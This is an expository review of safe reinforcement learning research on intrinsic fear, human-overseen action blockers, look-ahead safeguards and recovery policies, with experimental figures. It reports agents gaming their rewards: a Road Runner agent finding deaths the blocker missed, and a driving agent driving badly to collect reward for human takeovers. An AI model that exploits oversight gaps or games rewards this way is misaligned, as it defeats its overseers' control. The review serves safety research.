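Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues studied deep Q-networks (DQNs) in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018, first circulated in 2016). A DQN is an agent that uses a neural network to estimate Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and it trains on a replay buffer, a store of past experience. The researchers found that these agents learned to avoid a catastrophe but returned to it from time to time for as long as training continued.

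They designed a very simple task, Adventure Seeker, to show this. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player left or right by 0.01, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward is the player's height, which increases to the right. Falling off either edge ends the episode. A good policy moves right when the player is below some threshold position and left when the player is above it. The DQN learned such a policy quickly, but with further training it came to always move right.

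Lipton and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting. Once the agent stops falling, the old falls either drop out of the buffer or become a tiny share of it. The network then adjusts to data in which higher is always better. An agent that keeps a separate table entry for each state does not have this problem, because updating one entry does not change the others.

Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates how likely a state is to lead to a catastrophe within a few steps. After each catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last k states before it into a "danger" buffer and the earlier states of the episode into a "safe" buffer. The number k is called the fear radius. The second network trains on equal numbers of examples from the two buffers, so the danger examples never become rare. Its output F(s), between 0 and 1, reduces the value that the DQN learns to predict:

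y = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′).

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. The paper omits γ here but includes it in the ordinary version of the formula. In Adventure Seeker, with k = 5 and λ = 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Training an ordinary DQN more often on its past catastrophes did not help.

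### How far back the penalty has to reach

A radius of five steps is enough on the hill because the danger there is nearly local. A player at 0.96 who steps left would fall only if the noise were five times its usual size. Cart-Pole, in which the agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole upright, needs a longer radius because a tilting pole gathers speed. When Lipton and colleagues tried a short radius in this task, some agents survived for millions of steps and others kept failing. In the bad runs, the second network gave a danger score above zero for exactly the five moves before each failure, when it was already too late to recover. In the more successful runs, it often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5, and the researchers suspect that this gradual warning was more useful to the agent. They settled on a radius of 20.

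They report that, across their experiments, intrinsic fear does not seem to help if the fear radius is too small. The penalty then applies only to states in the irrecoverable set U, from which a catastrophe is inevitable. In principle, the agent could still learn from this penalty, because Q-learning passes values back from each state to the one before it. But the penalty would have to travel back to the error that made the catastrophe inevitable through the DQN's own estimates, which the agent forgets.

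The designer therefore has to know roughly how long before a catastrophe the decisive error happens. A very large radius is not a safe substitute. Covering lost points in Pong, for example, would require a radius of several hundred frames, which would label good moves as dangerous along with bad ones. If an episode is shorter than the radius, all of its states go into the danger buffer. The labels also depend on how well the agent plays, because a state counts as dangerous if the agent failed soon after it, even if a better policy would have recovered.

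A larger radius also weakens the theoretical guarantee, because it adds danger states and so tends to increase the time the best policy spends in them. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, intrinsic fear reduces the best achievable average reward by at most λε per step. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005. With λ = 40, the value for Adventure Seeker, the loss could be as high as 0.4 for the same ε, and the bound no longer rules out losing all the reward once ε reaches 0.025.

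This theorem assumes a perfect danger score. A second theorem shows that the reward lost by using an imperfect one shrinks as the number of training examples N grows. Its proof bounds the score's error rate by 3,200 · (V + ln(1/δ)) / N, where V measures the network's complexity and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Even for V = 100 and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1 percent would require about 33 million examples. Both theorems concern lost reward, and neither limits the number of catastrophes.

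### A penalty is also a price

Lipton and colleagues tested intrinsic fear on three Atari games, counting every lost life as a catastrophe and using a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. In Asteroids, intrinsic fear led to more reward and fewer catastrophes. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary DQN never scored within the time allowed, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross. In Seaquest, the agent with intrinsic fear earned much more reward but died about as often as before. The researchers suggest it may have found a strategy in which the extra points outweighed the lost lives. At these settings, the penalties before a death add up to roughly 3 units of reward, so any fatal manoeuvre that earns more than that can still be worthwhile.

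A larger penalty would remove this incentive, but the size needed grows with the delay between the error and the catastrophe, as the next section explains. No penalty can prevent the first catastrophe, because the second network starts with an empty danger buffer. Intrinsic fear can reduce how often an agent repeats a mistake, which may be enough for a robot that can survive a few falls but not for a car among pedestrians.

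### A human who blocks actions

Preventing the first catastrophe as well requires intervening before the action takes effect. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes an overseer who stands between the agent and its environment. In one example, a grid world contains lava pits that carry a 200-point penalty. If the agent tries to step into one, the overseer blocks the action, leaves the agent where it is and gives it the penalty anyway, so the agent learns about lava without touching it. In a small world, a program can store each blocked action in a table, and the overseer can leave once the agent has tried every action that needs blocking. A video game has too many possible screens for a table, so a classifier must generalise from examples. Abel and colleagues only outlined this version, and in their experiments a program stood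 in for the human.

Saunders and colleagues carried it out with real overseers, two of the paper's four authors, and named it human intervention reinforcement learning, or HIRL. It has three phases:

1. A new agent starts to play while the game runs slowly. At every step, the overseer sees the state and the action that the agent proposes. If the action is catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe action to the game instead and gives the agent a penalty. The program records each state and proposed action and whether the human blocked it. This phase lasted 4.5 hours.
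2. The game pauses, and the researchers train a blocker, a neural network that imitates the human's decisions. It outputs a score for each action and blocks those above a threshold. The researchers start with a very low threshold, which causes many false alarms, and raise it until the agent can learn the game.
3. The blocker replaces the human, and the game runs at full speed for 12 to 24 hours. The blocker stays in place permanently, so it can still stop an agent that acts at random or has forgotten a danger.

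The table shows what the researchers counted as a catastrophe in each game and how HIRL performed. Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in every game.

| Game | Catastrophe | Replacement for a blocked action | Result with HIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Paddle enters the zone at the bottom of the screen | Always "up" | None |
| Space Invaders | Agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same action without firing | None |
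| Road Runner | Agent loses a life on the first level | Agent has to choose again | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

The Pong and Space Invaders agents also played well, so blocking did not prevent them from learning. In Pong, the same blocker stopped every catastrophe by several other agents, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, the reduced death rate was still about 100 per million frames.

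In Space Invaders, after the overseer blocked the agent from shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it, where it received no penalties. The overseer would have needed an estimated 70 hours to collect examples for the other two barriers. The researchers solved this by starting some episodes with the agent in the middle or on the right. This is easy in a game, but with a real machine someone would have to know where the untested dangers were and put the machine near them.

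### Why the penalty alone kept failing

To find out whether the blocking was necessary, Saunders and colleagues trained other agents with blocking only at the start, when a human blocked all catastrophes, as in HIRL. After that, the agents still received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but their actions were no longer blocked. They caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the three games.

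In Pong and Road Runner, the explanation suggested for Seaquest does not work, because the penalty was larger than all the reward the agent could earn in an episode. No catastrophe could have been worth its price. (In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm reduced every reward and penalty to +1 or −1, so that game cannot separate the two explanations.)

Saunders and colleagues then tested two other explanations in Pong. The agent might have entered the zone by chance, because its policy was partly random, or further training might have erased what its network had learned about the danger. They counted how often the HIRL agent attempted a catastrophe, while the blocker still prevented any from happening. In some tests they made the agent always take its most probable action, and in some they stopped the network from learning.

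| Policy | Network still learning? | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Yes | 0.012 |
| Most probable action | Yes | 0.079 |
| Random | No | 0.003 |
| Most probable action | No | 0 |

Removing the randomness while the agent was still learning raised the rate. Stopping the learning reduced the rate by three quarters for the random policy and to zero for the one without randomness. Forgetting was therefore the main cause, though chance accounted for some attempts. After the agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3.

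An engineer could freeze the network once it performs well, but the agent would then stop learning, and freezing the network does not help during training. In the three-page version of the paper, Saunders and colleagues point out that the blocker avoids forgetting because it does not change after the second phase.

Recent experiments have also found forgetting in agents whose environment changes. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (2025) found that an agent trained under a cost constraint forgot more than one trained using elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to the parts of a network that mattered most for earlier tasks. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) found that three constrained methods reduced safety violations but forgot more than the alternatives. Safe EWC, which combines weight consolidation with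 attention to safety costs, had the fewest violations and the second-lowest forgetting in one set of tests, but it earned less reward. These agents forgot because their tasks changed, whereas the Pong agent, whose game stayed the same, forgot because its own improvement changed the data it trained on.

### Why Road Runner defeated the blocker

All three games used local catastrophes, so non-locality does not explain the failure in Road Runner. The player usually dies by touching the coyote that chases it, and on the first level it can avoid this just by running away. The game was harder for the blocker because the player can die in many different-looking situations and because the agent had a reason to find them.

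A known flaw in the scoring gave the agent a reason to die. If the player dies at the right moment, the game repeats part of the first level, where the agent can earn more points than it could on the second. An early version of the blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, and deaths were rare at first. After 16 million frames, the agent discovered another way of dying, in a situation that looked unlike the blocker's training examples. The death rate then rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

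The agent had no knowledge of the blocker. It tried actions at random and repeated those that brought reward. In HIRL the blocker also triggers the penalty, so the agent receives no penalty for a death the blocker fails to detect, and may earn points. Training therefore steers the agent towards the blocker's mistakes. Saunders and colleagues compare this to a random search for adversarial examples, inputs that cause a classifier to fail.

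The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames used to train the blocker, then trained it again. This reduced the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, the figure in the table. A few careless labels had therefore caused most of the deaths, but correcting them did not prevent the rest.

A good result on test examples also provides little information about rare failures. If a blocker catches all 120 new examples in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The trained Pong agent attempted about one catastrophe per 100,000 frames, so at that miss rate two or three catastrophes would get through in ten million frames. This calculation assumes that later attempts resemble the test examples, and in Road Runner they did not.

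### The cost of the overseer's time

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time that HIRL needs with the formula

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples that the blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations of all kinds for each catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. This gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

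The figure is low because a new agent attempts catastrophes constantly. After about 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid them, and ρ rose to around 100,000. A more careful agent attempts fewer catastrophes, so it takes longer to collect the examples needed to train a blocker. If the overseer had started with an agent this careful, collecting the same 120 examples to teach a blocker about one strip of the screen would have taken 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days without a break, or more than 330 eight-hour working days.

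Rare or distant dangers cause the same difficulty. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms, the player can die by walking off a ledge. The agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing them would take at least a year, and at 0.8 seconds per frame it would take two and a half years. HIRL still takes much less human time than permanent supervision. For Space Invaders, the shorter paper compares 4 hours of labelling with an estimated 125 hours to oversee all of training.

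A person can hardly judge an observation in less than a tenth of a second, so Saunders and colleagues look for ways to reduce the other two factors. An agent that deliberately sought out catastrophes while the overseer blocked them would lower ρ. The human could also take breaks while the agent is in familiar situations, but the program that decides when to call the human back would then have to recognise every new danger.

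*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) tries to reduce the human's work by having the agent learn a model of its environment. At each step, the agent uses the model to simulate many random sequences of actions, then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted reward. A human blocks dangerous actions for up to 1,000 steps, and then a trained blocker takes over. After 200 episodes, the successful runs serve as a starting point for an ordinary model-free agent, which continues to learn behind the blocker.

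The researchers counted catastrophes during training in two small grid worlds, where the danger was stepping into fire or water.

| Method | Fire world | Water world |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free agent | 162 | 188 |
| Model-free agent with blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Agent with environment model | 49 | 100 |
| Agent with environment model and blocker | 7 | 22 |

In the water world, the blocker alone prevented about a sixth of the catastrophes, the environment model alone prevented nearly half, and the combination prevented 88 percent. Prakash and colleagues argue that data from the model-based agent also makes the blocker better. Their figures support this for false alarms. After 1,000 steps of human labels, 81 percent of the actions that the blocker stopped were dangerous, compared with 70 percent when the data came from a model-free agent. They also claim that it misses fewer dangerous actions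 on average, but across the four amounts of training data they tested, it caught an average of 98 percent of them, slightly less than the other blocker's 98.5 percent.

After 1,000 steps, the new blocker caught every dangerous action in its test set, yet the agent it was overseeing still entered the water 22 times. These worlds are tiny and their catastrophes are local. As in Road Runner, the blocker did well on the data it had but then encountered situations that the data didn't cover.

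### What a non-local catastrophe would demand of the overseer

Abel and colleagues had already noted that the overseer of a fast-moving car has to recognise danger some time before a crash. Adapting HIRL to such cases would require changing more than when the overseer presses the button.

Replacing a single action would not always be enough to stop the Pong agent from losing points, so an overseer might have to correct many moves in a row. The overseer's labels would also be less reliable, because even a good player cannot always tell which frame contained the decisive error.

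In these experiments, the blocker received a single image and the proposed action. One image shows whether the paddle is close to the bottom but not which way the ball is moving, so a blocker for lost points would also need several successive images. It would have to learn how the ball bounces and how the opponent plays. In the formula for human time, t would rise because each judgement is harder, and N would rise because the blocker has more to learn. The ratio ρ might not rise at first, since a new agent loses points all the time.

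A theorem by Abel and colleagues concerns an overseer who can estimate the long-run value of every action with an error of at most β, and who blocks any action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate. This overseer never blocks the best action, and every action that gets through is at most 4β worse than the best. If a decisive error lowers long-run value by 200 points, estimates accurate to within just under 50 points are enough to block it, however late the damage appears. The theorem covers non-local catastrophes because long-run value includes delayed consequences, but it assumes the overseer already has the knowledge that is hard to get in those cases. The paper states the 4β bound for the agent's whole policy, but the proof covers only single actions, and the losses from a series of permitted mistakes can add up to more than 4β.

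### Overseers who take the wheel

Researchers who train driving agents often let the overseer take control instead of blocking single actions. This suits non-local dangers better, because the human can take over early and keep steering until the car is safe. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) trained agents this way in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with heavy traffic. When the human takes over, the algorithm assigns a value of +1 to the human's action and −1 to the agent's rejected action. It then spreads these values to earlier situations, and the agent needs no other reward.

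Peng and colleagues first considered giving the agent a reward of +1 whenever the human was in control. In a preliminary experiment, the agent learned nothing useful, because it could collect that reward by driving so badly that the human always took over.

Forgetting also reappeared. As the agent improved, interventions became rare, and the agent's own data far outnumbered them. The agent sometimes failed to accelerate at the start of an episode, although the human had demonstrated this several times. The researchers fixed the problem by drawing half of every training batch from the human's interventions, much as intrinsic fear draws half of its examples from the danger buffer.

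In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) refined the method by having the agent estimate a range of outcomes instead of a single value. Both teams counted crashes during training, and the last column gives rates calculated from those counts.

| Experiment | Who drives | Steps | Crashes | Crashes per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Agent alone, safest algorithm | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 1.7 |
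| Peng and colleagues | Agent alone, least safe algorithm | 1,000,000 | 24,340 | 24.3 |
| Peng and colleagues | Agent with overseer | 40,000 | 77 | 1.9 |
| Peng and colleagues | Human alone | 30,000 | 39 | 1.3 |
| Li and colleagues | Agent alone, safest algorithm | 1,000,000 | 7,440 | 7.4 |
| Li and colleagues | Agent with overseer | 50,000 | 32 | 0.6 |
| Li and colleagues | Human alone | 50,000 | 23 | 0.5 |

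Both papers stress that agents with an overseer crashed far fewer times in total, but the agents without one drove 20 to 25 times as far. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, the crash rate per step was no lower with an overseer than for the safest agent on its own. Comparing these rates is somewhat unfair to the overseer, because the agents without one had most of their million steps to improve, and their early driving was probably more dangerous than their average. The overseer's benefit was faster learning, as the agent needed only 40,000 steps to learn what took other agents far longer. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the crash rate with an overseer was less than a tenth of the rate without one.

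Neither overseer prevented every crash, and the humans also crashed when they drove alone. In these experiments, the overseer's skill limited how safe the training could be. The agents also did not become safe enough to drive unsupervised. In tests on new roads without a human, the agent trained by Peng and colleagues crashed 0.9 times per episode, and the one trained by Li and colleagues crashed 0.3 times. HIRL would have kept a blocker in place at this stage, but these methods provide no replacement for the human overseer.

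Li and colleagues also trained a real vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and other cars. A driver could take over at any time with the steering wheel, the pedals or a button. Training took 100,000 steps at ten decisions per second, which is a little under three hours, although the paper says about two. After 80,000 steps, the vehicle completed its training route without help. For this experiment, the researchers report how often the driver took over, but not the number of crashes or near misses.

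All of this depends on an alert human, which Peng and colleagues list among their assumptions. Their overseers found agents with random policies exhausting to supervise, because the car kept wobbling and it was hard to react when it suddenly headed for the side of the road. The researchers therefore removed the randomness from the agent's actions, which made oversight easier but also took away a common means of exploration. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) argues that fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long people can supervise a robot's training, and proposes a method that works without a human overseer.

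*UniIntervene++* (2026) uses a learned intervention agent to decide when to take over from a robot's policy, what to do and when to hand control back, with a human available as a last resort. Unlike the blocker in HIRL, the agent continues to learn alongside the policy. This could help it adapt as the robot's behaviour changes, which the Road Runner blocker failed to do, but it could also expose the agent to the forgetting that Saunders and colleagues avoided by keeping their blocker fixed.

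## Experiments with look-ahead and fallback policies

The blockers in the previous section evaluated one proposed action at a time, so they could prevent only harm that the next action would cause. Other researchers have trained networks to predict how the environment behaves, so that a safeguard can estimate where an action will lead. Such a safeguard also needs a fallback policy that takes over when it detects danger, because rejecting a single action does not stop a vehicle that is already moving too fast.

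### Correcting one action at a time

The simplest version looks one step ahead. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, had in mind machines such as data-centre cooling systems, where a few measured quantities must stay below fixed limits. They train a small neural network to predict how an action will change each quantity by the next step:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a.

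Here c is the measured quantity, a is the action (a list of numbers, such as valve settings) and g(s) is the network's output, which gives the effect of each part of the action on c. The agent proposes an action μ, and a "safety layer" finds the closest action whose predicted result stays within the limit L. Because the prediction is linear in the action, the solution takes only a little arithmetic:

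a* = μ − λg, where λ = max(0, (g · μ + c − L) / (g · g)).

Suppose a server room is at 26 degrees, the limit is 27, and each unit of reduction in cooling adds half a degree. If the agent proposes a reduction of 4 units, the predicted temperature is 28. Then λ = (2 + 26 − 27) / 0.25 = 4, and the layer changes the action to 4 − 4 × 0.5 = 2 units, which lowers the prediction to 27. The formula assumes that the agent risks exceeding at most one limit at a time. Dalal and colleagues consider this reasonable for an object moving among obstacles, since usually only one obstacle is nearest.

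The researchers tested the safety layer in four simulated tasks. In two, the agent set a ball's velocity directly, and in the other two it fired the thrusters of a spaceship, which kept drifting afterwards. They counted violations in a test episode after each training episode. With the safety layer, neither the ball nor the spaceship crossed a boundary in any of the ten training runs for each task. The researchers also tried penalizing the agent for coming close to the boundary, using six different distances, but a large share of episodes still ended in a violation. The spaceship learned to reach its target only with the safety layer, because without it collisions kept ending the episodes early.

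Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that some actions have long-term effects, which may make their goal of zero violations unattainable. They assume that in their systems, changing the action in one step or a few is enough to prevent violations. For the drifting spaceship, they left a gap of 0.05 between the limit in the formula and the actual wall, in a corridor 1 unit wide. But stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so a gap of fixed width is enough only up to a certain speed, and choosing the width requires knowing how the ship brakes. Above that speed, the formula gives a thrust greater than the engines can produce, because it contains no upper limit on the action.

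Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) make a related criticism in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*. They point out that methods that check only the next state often assume that if that state is safe, safe actions will remain available afterwards. In the terms used earlier, these methods assume that the catastrophe is local or that the designer has already made it local with a margin.

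### Two pucks on the same map

*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) directly tested the distinction between local and non-local catastrophes. In its simulation, a puck has to reach a random target without entering a forbidden area in the middle of the map. The puck's top speed is 0.025 units per step. In one version it can change its speed by up to 0.025 per step, so it can stop at once and the catastrophe is local. In the other it can change its speed by only 0.002 per step, so it needs 13 steps to stop from top speed and the catastrophe is non-local. It travels about 0.15 units while braking, six times as far as it moves in one step at top speed.

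Their method, MBHI, adds look-ahead to HIRL, in which a blocker imitates a human overseer. Before each real action, it works as follows:

1. Four neural networks, which have learned from experience to predict the next state, each simulate what will happen if the agent follows its current policy for K steps.
2. Four blockers, which have learned from human labels, score the danger of every simulated step between 0 and 1. The method averages these scores at each step and takes the highest average along the way.
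3. If the result is below a threshold, the agent carries out its action. Otherwise a planner takes over. It generates 128 sequences of ten actions, improves them using the predicted reward and danger, and carries out the first action of the best sequence. The check then starts again from the new state.

In symbols, the danger score is

p = max over k ≤ K of the average over i and j of Bᵢ(sₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁, sₖ),

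where Bᵢ is one of the blockers and network j has simulated the states. (The printed formula for the planner adds the predicted danger to the score it maximises, although the text says the planner should steer away from danger.)

Xu and colleagues set K to 1 for the puck that stops at once and to 10 for the other, which needs 13 steps to stop. Ten steps are enough as long as the simulation reaches the obstacle before the puck reaches the last point where it can brake in time. The simulation follows the agent's current policy, which usually isn't braking. A puck that keeps its top speed covers 0.25 units in ten steps, so the simulation reveals a collision while the puck still has more than the 0.15 units it needs to stop.

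For comparison, the researchers gave HIRL the same learning algorithm, blockers and planner, but no look-ahead. HIRL prevented the local catastrophe but not the non-local one. It also failed in three other tasks, in which a robot arm had to avoid a bar and a four-legged robot had to stay between two lines or walk around an obstacle. MBHI caused almost no catastrophes in either puck world, and the researchers report that it was also effective in the other tasks. Each result comes from five training runs.

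The human overseers labelled only the obstacle itself, which took about 0.1 seconds per label. The prediction networks learned how the puck moves, so the overseers did not have to judge momentum or braking distance. This is useful because people recognise a collision more easily than the mistake that made it inevitable. Labelling took about three hours for the pucks and the arm, which is more than 100,000 labels at that rate, and about five hours for the four-legged robot.

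MBHI differs from HIRL in two ways besides look-ahead, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of look-ahead. The HIRL agent receives a penalty only when the blocker stops it, while the MBHI agent's penalty rises gradually with the danger score. MBHI also rewards the agent for visiting places where its prediction networks disagree, unless the blockers classify them as dangerous. In the world with the local catastrophe, where both methods check one step ahead, MBHI still learned faster, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its extra exploration.

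A separate test that varied only K, the length of the simulation, is therefore better evidence. Once K was large enough, increasing it hardly changed the number of catastrophes and mainly added computation, as one would expect if a fixed braking distance causes the danger. The designer must therefore choose K to suit the task. Xu and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest that future versions adapt K automatically.

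A second weakness is how MBHI combines its predictions. It averages the scores of its four networks and, in the puck worlds, compares the average with a threshold of 0.96. If three networks predict a certain collision at some step and the fourth predicts a miss, the average is 0.75 and MBHI does not intervene. It therefore intervenes only when nearly all its networks agree, even though disagreement is a sign that the puck is in a situation they have not learned well.

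### How large a penalty must be when the catastrophe comes late

Thomas and colleagues warn that a robot may not have time to simulate the future before every action. They instead use look-ahead during training, with a penalty for catastrophes large enough that a path leading to one never earns more total reward than a safe path. The size of the penalty needed depends on how long after the decisive error the catastrophe happens.

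Suppose that rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and that after a catastrophe the agent receives −C at every step forever. Suppose also that once the agent has made a decisive error, the catastrophe follows within H steps. The most the agent can gain from the error is the maximum reward for H steps, followed by −C from then on. With discount factor γ, this is worth

(r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H) / (1 − γ).

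An agent that stays safe receives at least r_min at every step, which is worth r_min / (1 − γ). Staying safe is certain to be better if the first value is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max.

The penalty has to grow exponentially with the delay, because the agent discounts it by a factor of γ for every step before it arrives. The table shows the result for rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. The last column gives the one-time penalty, applied at the moment of the catastrophe, that is equivalent to the lasting penalty.

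| Delay H (steps) | Lasting penalty per step | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | about 15,100 |

The total reward this agent can collect is worth at most 100. A single penalty of 100 is enough to deter it from a fatal shortcut only if the penalty arrives within 68 steps. At a delay of 500 steps, the shortcut could still be worth taking even with a penalty of 10,000, a hundred times the maximum reward.

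An agent with a higher discount factor needs a smaller penalty. Raising γ to 0.999 reduces the lasting penalty for a delay of 500 steps from 151 to 0.65. Another solution is to penalize the agent earlier, as intrinsic fear does.

The calculation assumes that each action has one certain result. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch a version for random environments. An action counts as irrecoverable if even the best later behaviour leaves a risk of violation of at least p, and every such action must lead to a violation within H steps with a probability of at least q. The formula gives a usable penalty only if qγ^H is greater than p. For γ = 0.99 and H = 100, q must be more than 2.7 times p, so the risks of acceptable and unacceptable actions must differ clearly. Thomas and colleagues also remark that q cannot exceed p, which would rule the method out. They left experiments with random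 environments for later.

Even in a predictable environment, the formula describes only the best policy for the modified task, not how an agent can find that policy without first having the accidents the penalty is supposed to prevent.

### Learning from imagined accidents

In the method of Thomas and colleagues, most of the agent's accidents happen in simulation. An engineer supplies a function that identifies unsafe states, such as a robot lying on the ground. Several neural networks learn to predict the robot's movements from the data collected so far. The algorithm starts from states the robot has visited, simulates ten steps and trains the policy on the results. Nine tenths of the training examples come from these simulations. The policy is penalised when a simulated robot falls, so it can learn from falls without the real robot having to fall.

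The accompanying theorem covers models with errors, as long as the model gives a set of possible next states for each action that always includes the true one. The agent must assume that the worst state in the set will occur. If some action still has a value of at least r_min / (1 − γ) under this assumption, the agent's preferred action is safe. Far from familiar states, the set has to be very large to include the true next state, so probably no action will meet this condition, and the theorem then gives no guarantee.

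The agents in the experiments averaged the networks' predictions instead of assuming the worst as the theorem requires, because doing so was apparently too conservative and harmed exploration. The results therefore show how a related method performs in practice, without the theorem's guarantee.

The four simulated test robots were a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The cheetah's head was not allowed to touch the ground, and the others were not allowed to fall over. Across five training runs for each robot, the agents earned at least as much reward as several safety methods without a prediction model, with a fraction of the violations. An agent that also learned from simulated steps, but without the penalty, learned about as quickly but fell more often. This second comparison is more informative because it separates the effect of the penalty from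 the general benefit of having a model. With a higher penalty, the robots fell less often but took longer to learn to move.

Ten simulated steps were enough for these robots because a fall follows soon after a loss of balance. Thomas and colleagues also tried five steps and found ten slightly better. A catastrophe that becomes unavoidable hundreds of steps in advance would need a much longer, and therefore less accurate, simulation. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies imagined experience to hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one policy sets intermediate goals and another pursues them.

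### Handing control to a recovery policy

An agent that maximises one sum of reward and penalty has to learn two conflicting lessons at once. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, divide the work between two policies. The task policy cares only about reward, and the recovery policy cares only about getting away from danger. A third network, the safety critic, decides which of them acts. It estimates the discounted probability of a violation:

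Q(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) · γ_risk · E[Q(s′, a′)].

Here c(s) is 1 if the state s is a violation and 0 otherwise, and γ_risk is a discount factor that applies only to danger. The task policy proposes an action, but if Q is above a threshold ε_risk, the recovery policy acts instead and chooses the action with the lowest estimated danger. In one version, a network produces the recovery action directly, and in another, a planner searches for it with a learned model of the environment.

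When the recovery policy steps in, the task policy learns from the outcome as if its own proposal had caused it. In tests without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task. But relabelling also means that the task policy never experiences the consequences of its dangerous proposals. Training therefore doesn't teach it to be safe on its own, so the recovery policy has to stay in place afterwards.

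The simulated tests included mazes and a robot gripper that had to lift a red block without toppling the blocks around it. In the physical test, a surgical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit, had to move the tip of an instrument to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching printed obstacles, using only images from an overhead camera. Thananjeyan and colleagues report that Recovery RL was 2 to 20 times better than the next-best method in simulation and three times better on the physical robot, where each method had three training runs.

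These figures compare the ratio of successes to violations, with 1 added to each count to avoid division by zero. An agent with 100 successes and 4 violations scores 101/5, or about 20. An agent with 10 successes and no violations scores 11. The ratio is sensible when a violation means a toppled block or a scratched instrument, but it would rank the wrong agent first if a violation were a catastrophe. The researchers also tuned every method to maximise this ratio.

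### Warnings that come too late

The discount factor γ_risk determines how early the safety critic can warn of a violation. If a violation is certain to happen in k steps, Q equals γ_risk to the power k, and the recovery policy takes over only if Q exceeds ε_risk. With γ_risk = 0.75 and ε_risk = 0.25, the recovery policy takes over when a violation is certain to happen in four steps (Q ≈ 0.32) but not when it is certain to happen in five (Q ≈ 0.24).

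The table shows this calculation for the settings that Thananjeyan and colleagues used with the direct recovery policy. The last column shows how often they found the recovery policy already in control when a violation happened.

| Task | γ_risk | ε_risk | Earliest warning of a certain violation | Violations with recovery already active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.50 | 0.15 | 2 steps | 83% |
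| Maze seen through a camera | 0.65 | 0.10 | 5 steps | 72% |
| Lifting a block | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 steps | 95% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps | 55% |
| Surgical robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps | 0% |

Every time the surgical robot touched an obstacle, the safety critic had failed to detect the danger, so a better recovery policy would not have helped. When the gripper lifted a block with no moving arm nearby, the recovery policy was almost always active before a block toppled, but it failed to prevent the accident. The version with a planner had the same problem and was already in recovery in 98 percent of violations. Near the moving arm, that share was only 27 percent.

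Thananjeyan and colleagues find the high percentages encouraging. They argue that if the critic can detect danger that the recovery policy cannot handle, it could call a human supervisor. But they also count late warnings as failures of the recovery policy. A supervisor could help with a block that more skilful control would have kept upright, but not with one that was already certain to fall. The percentages do not separate these two cases. Telling them apart would require returning to the state in which the warning came and testing whether any sequence of actions could still have prevented the accident.

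A larger γ_risk gives earlier warnings. With a threshold of 0.3, the critic can detect a collision that is certain to happen in 13 steps only if γ_risk is at least 0.912. The slow-braking puck might need that much warning at top speed. But in the experiments, raising γ_risk too far made the critic mark so much of the map as dangerous that it became hard to tell safe states from unsafe ones.

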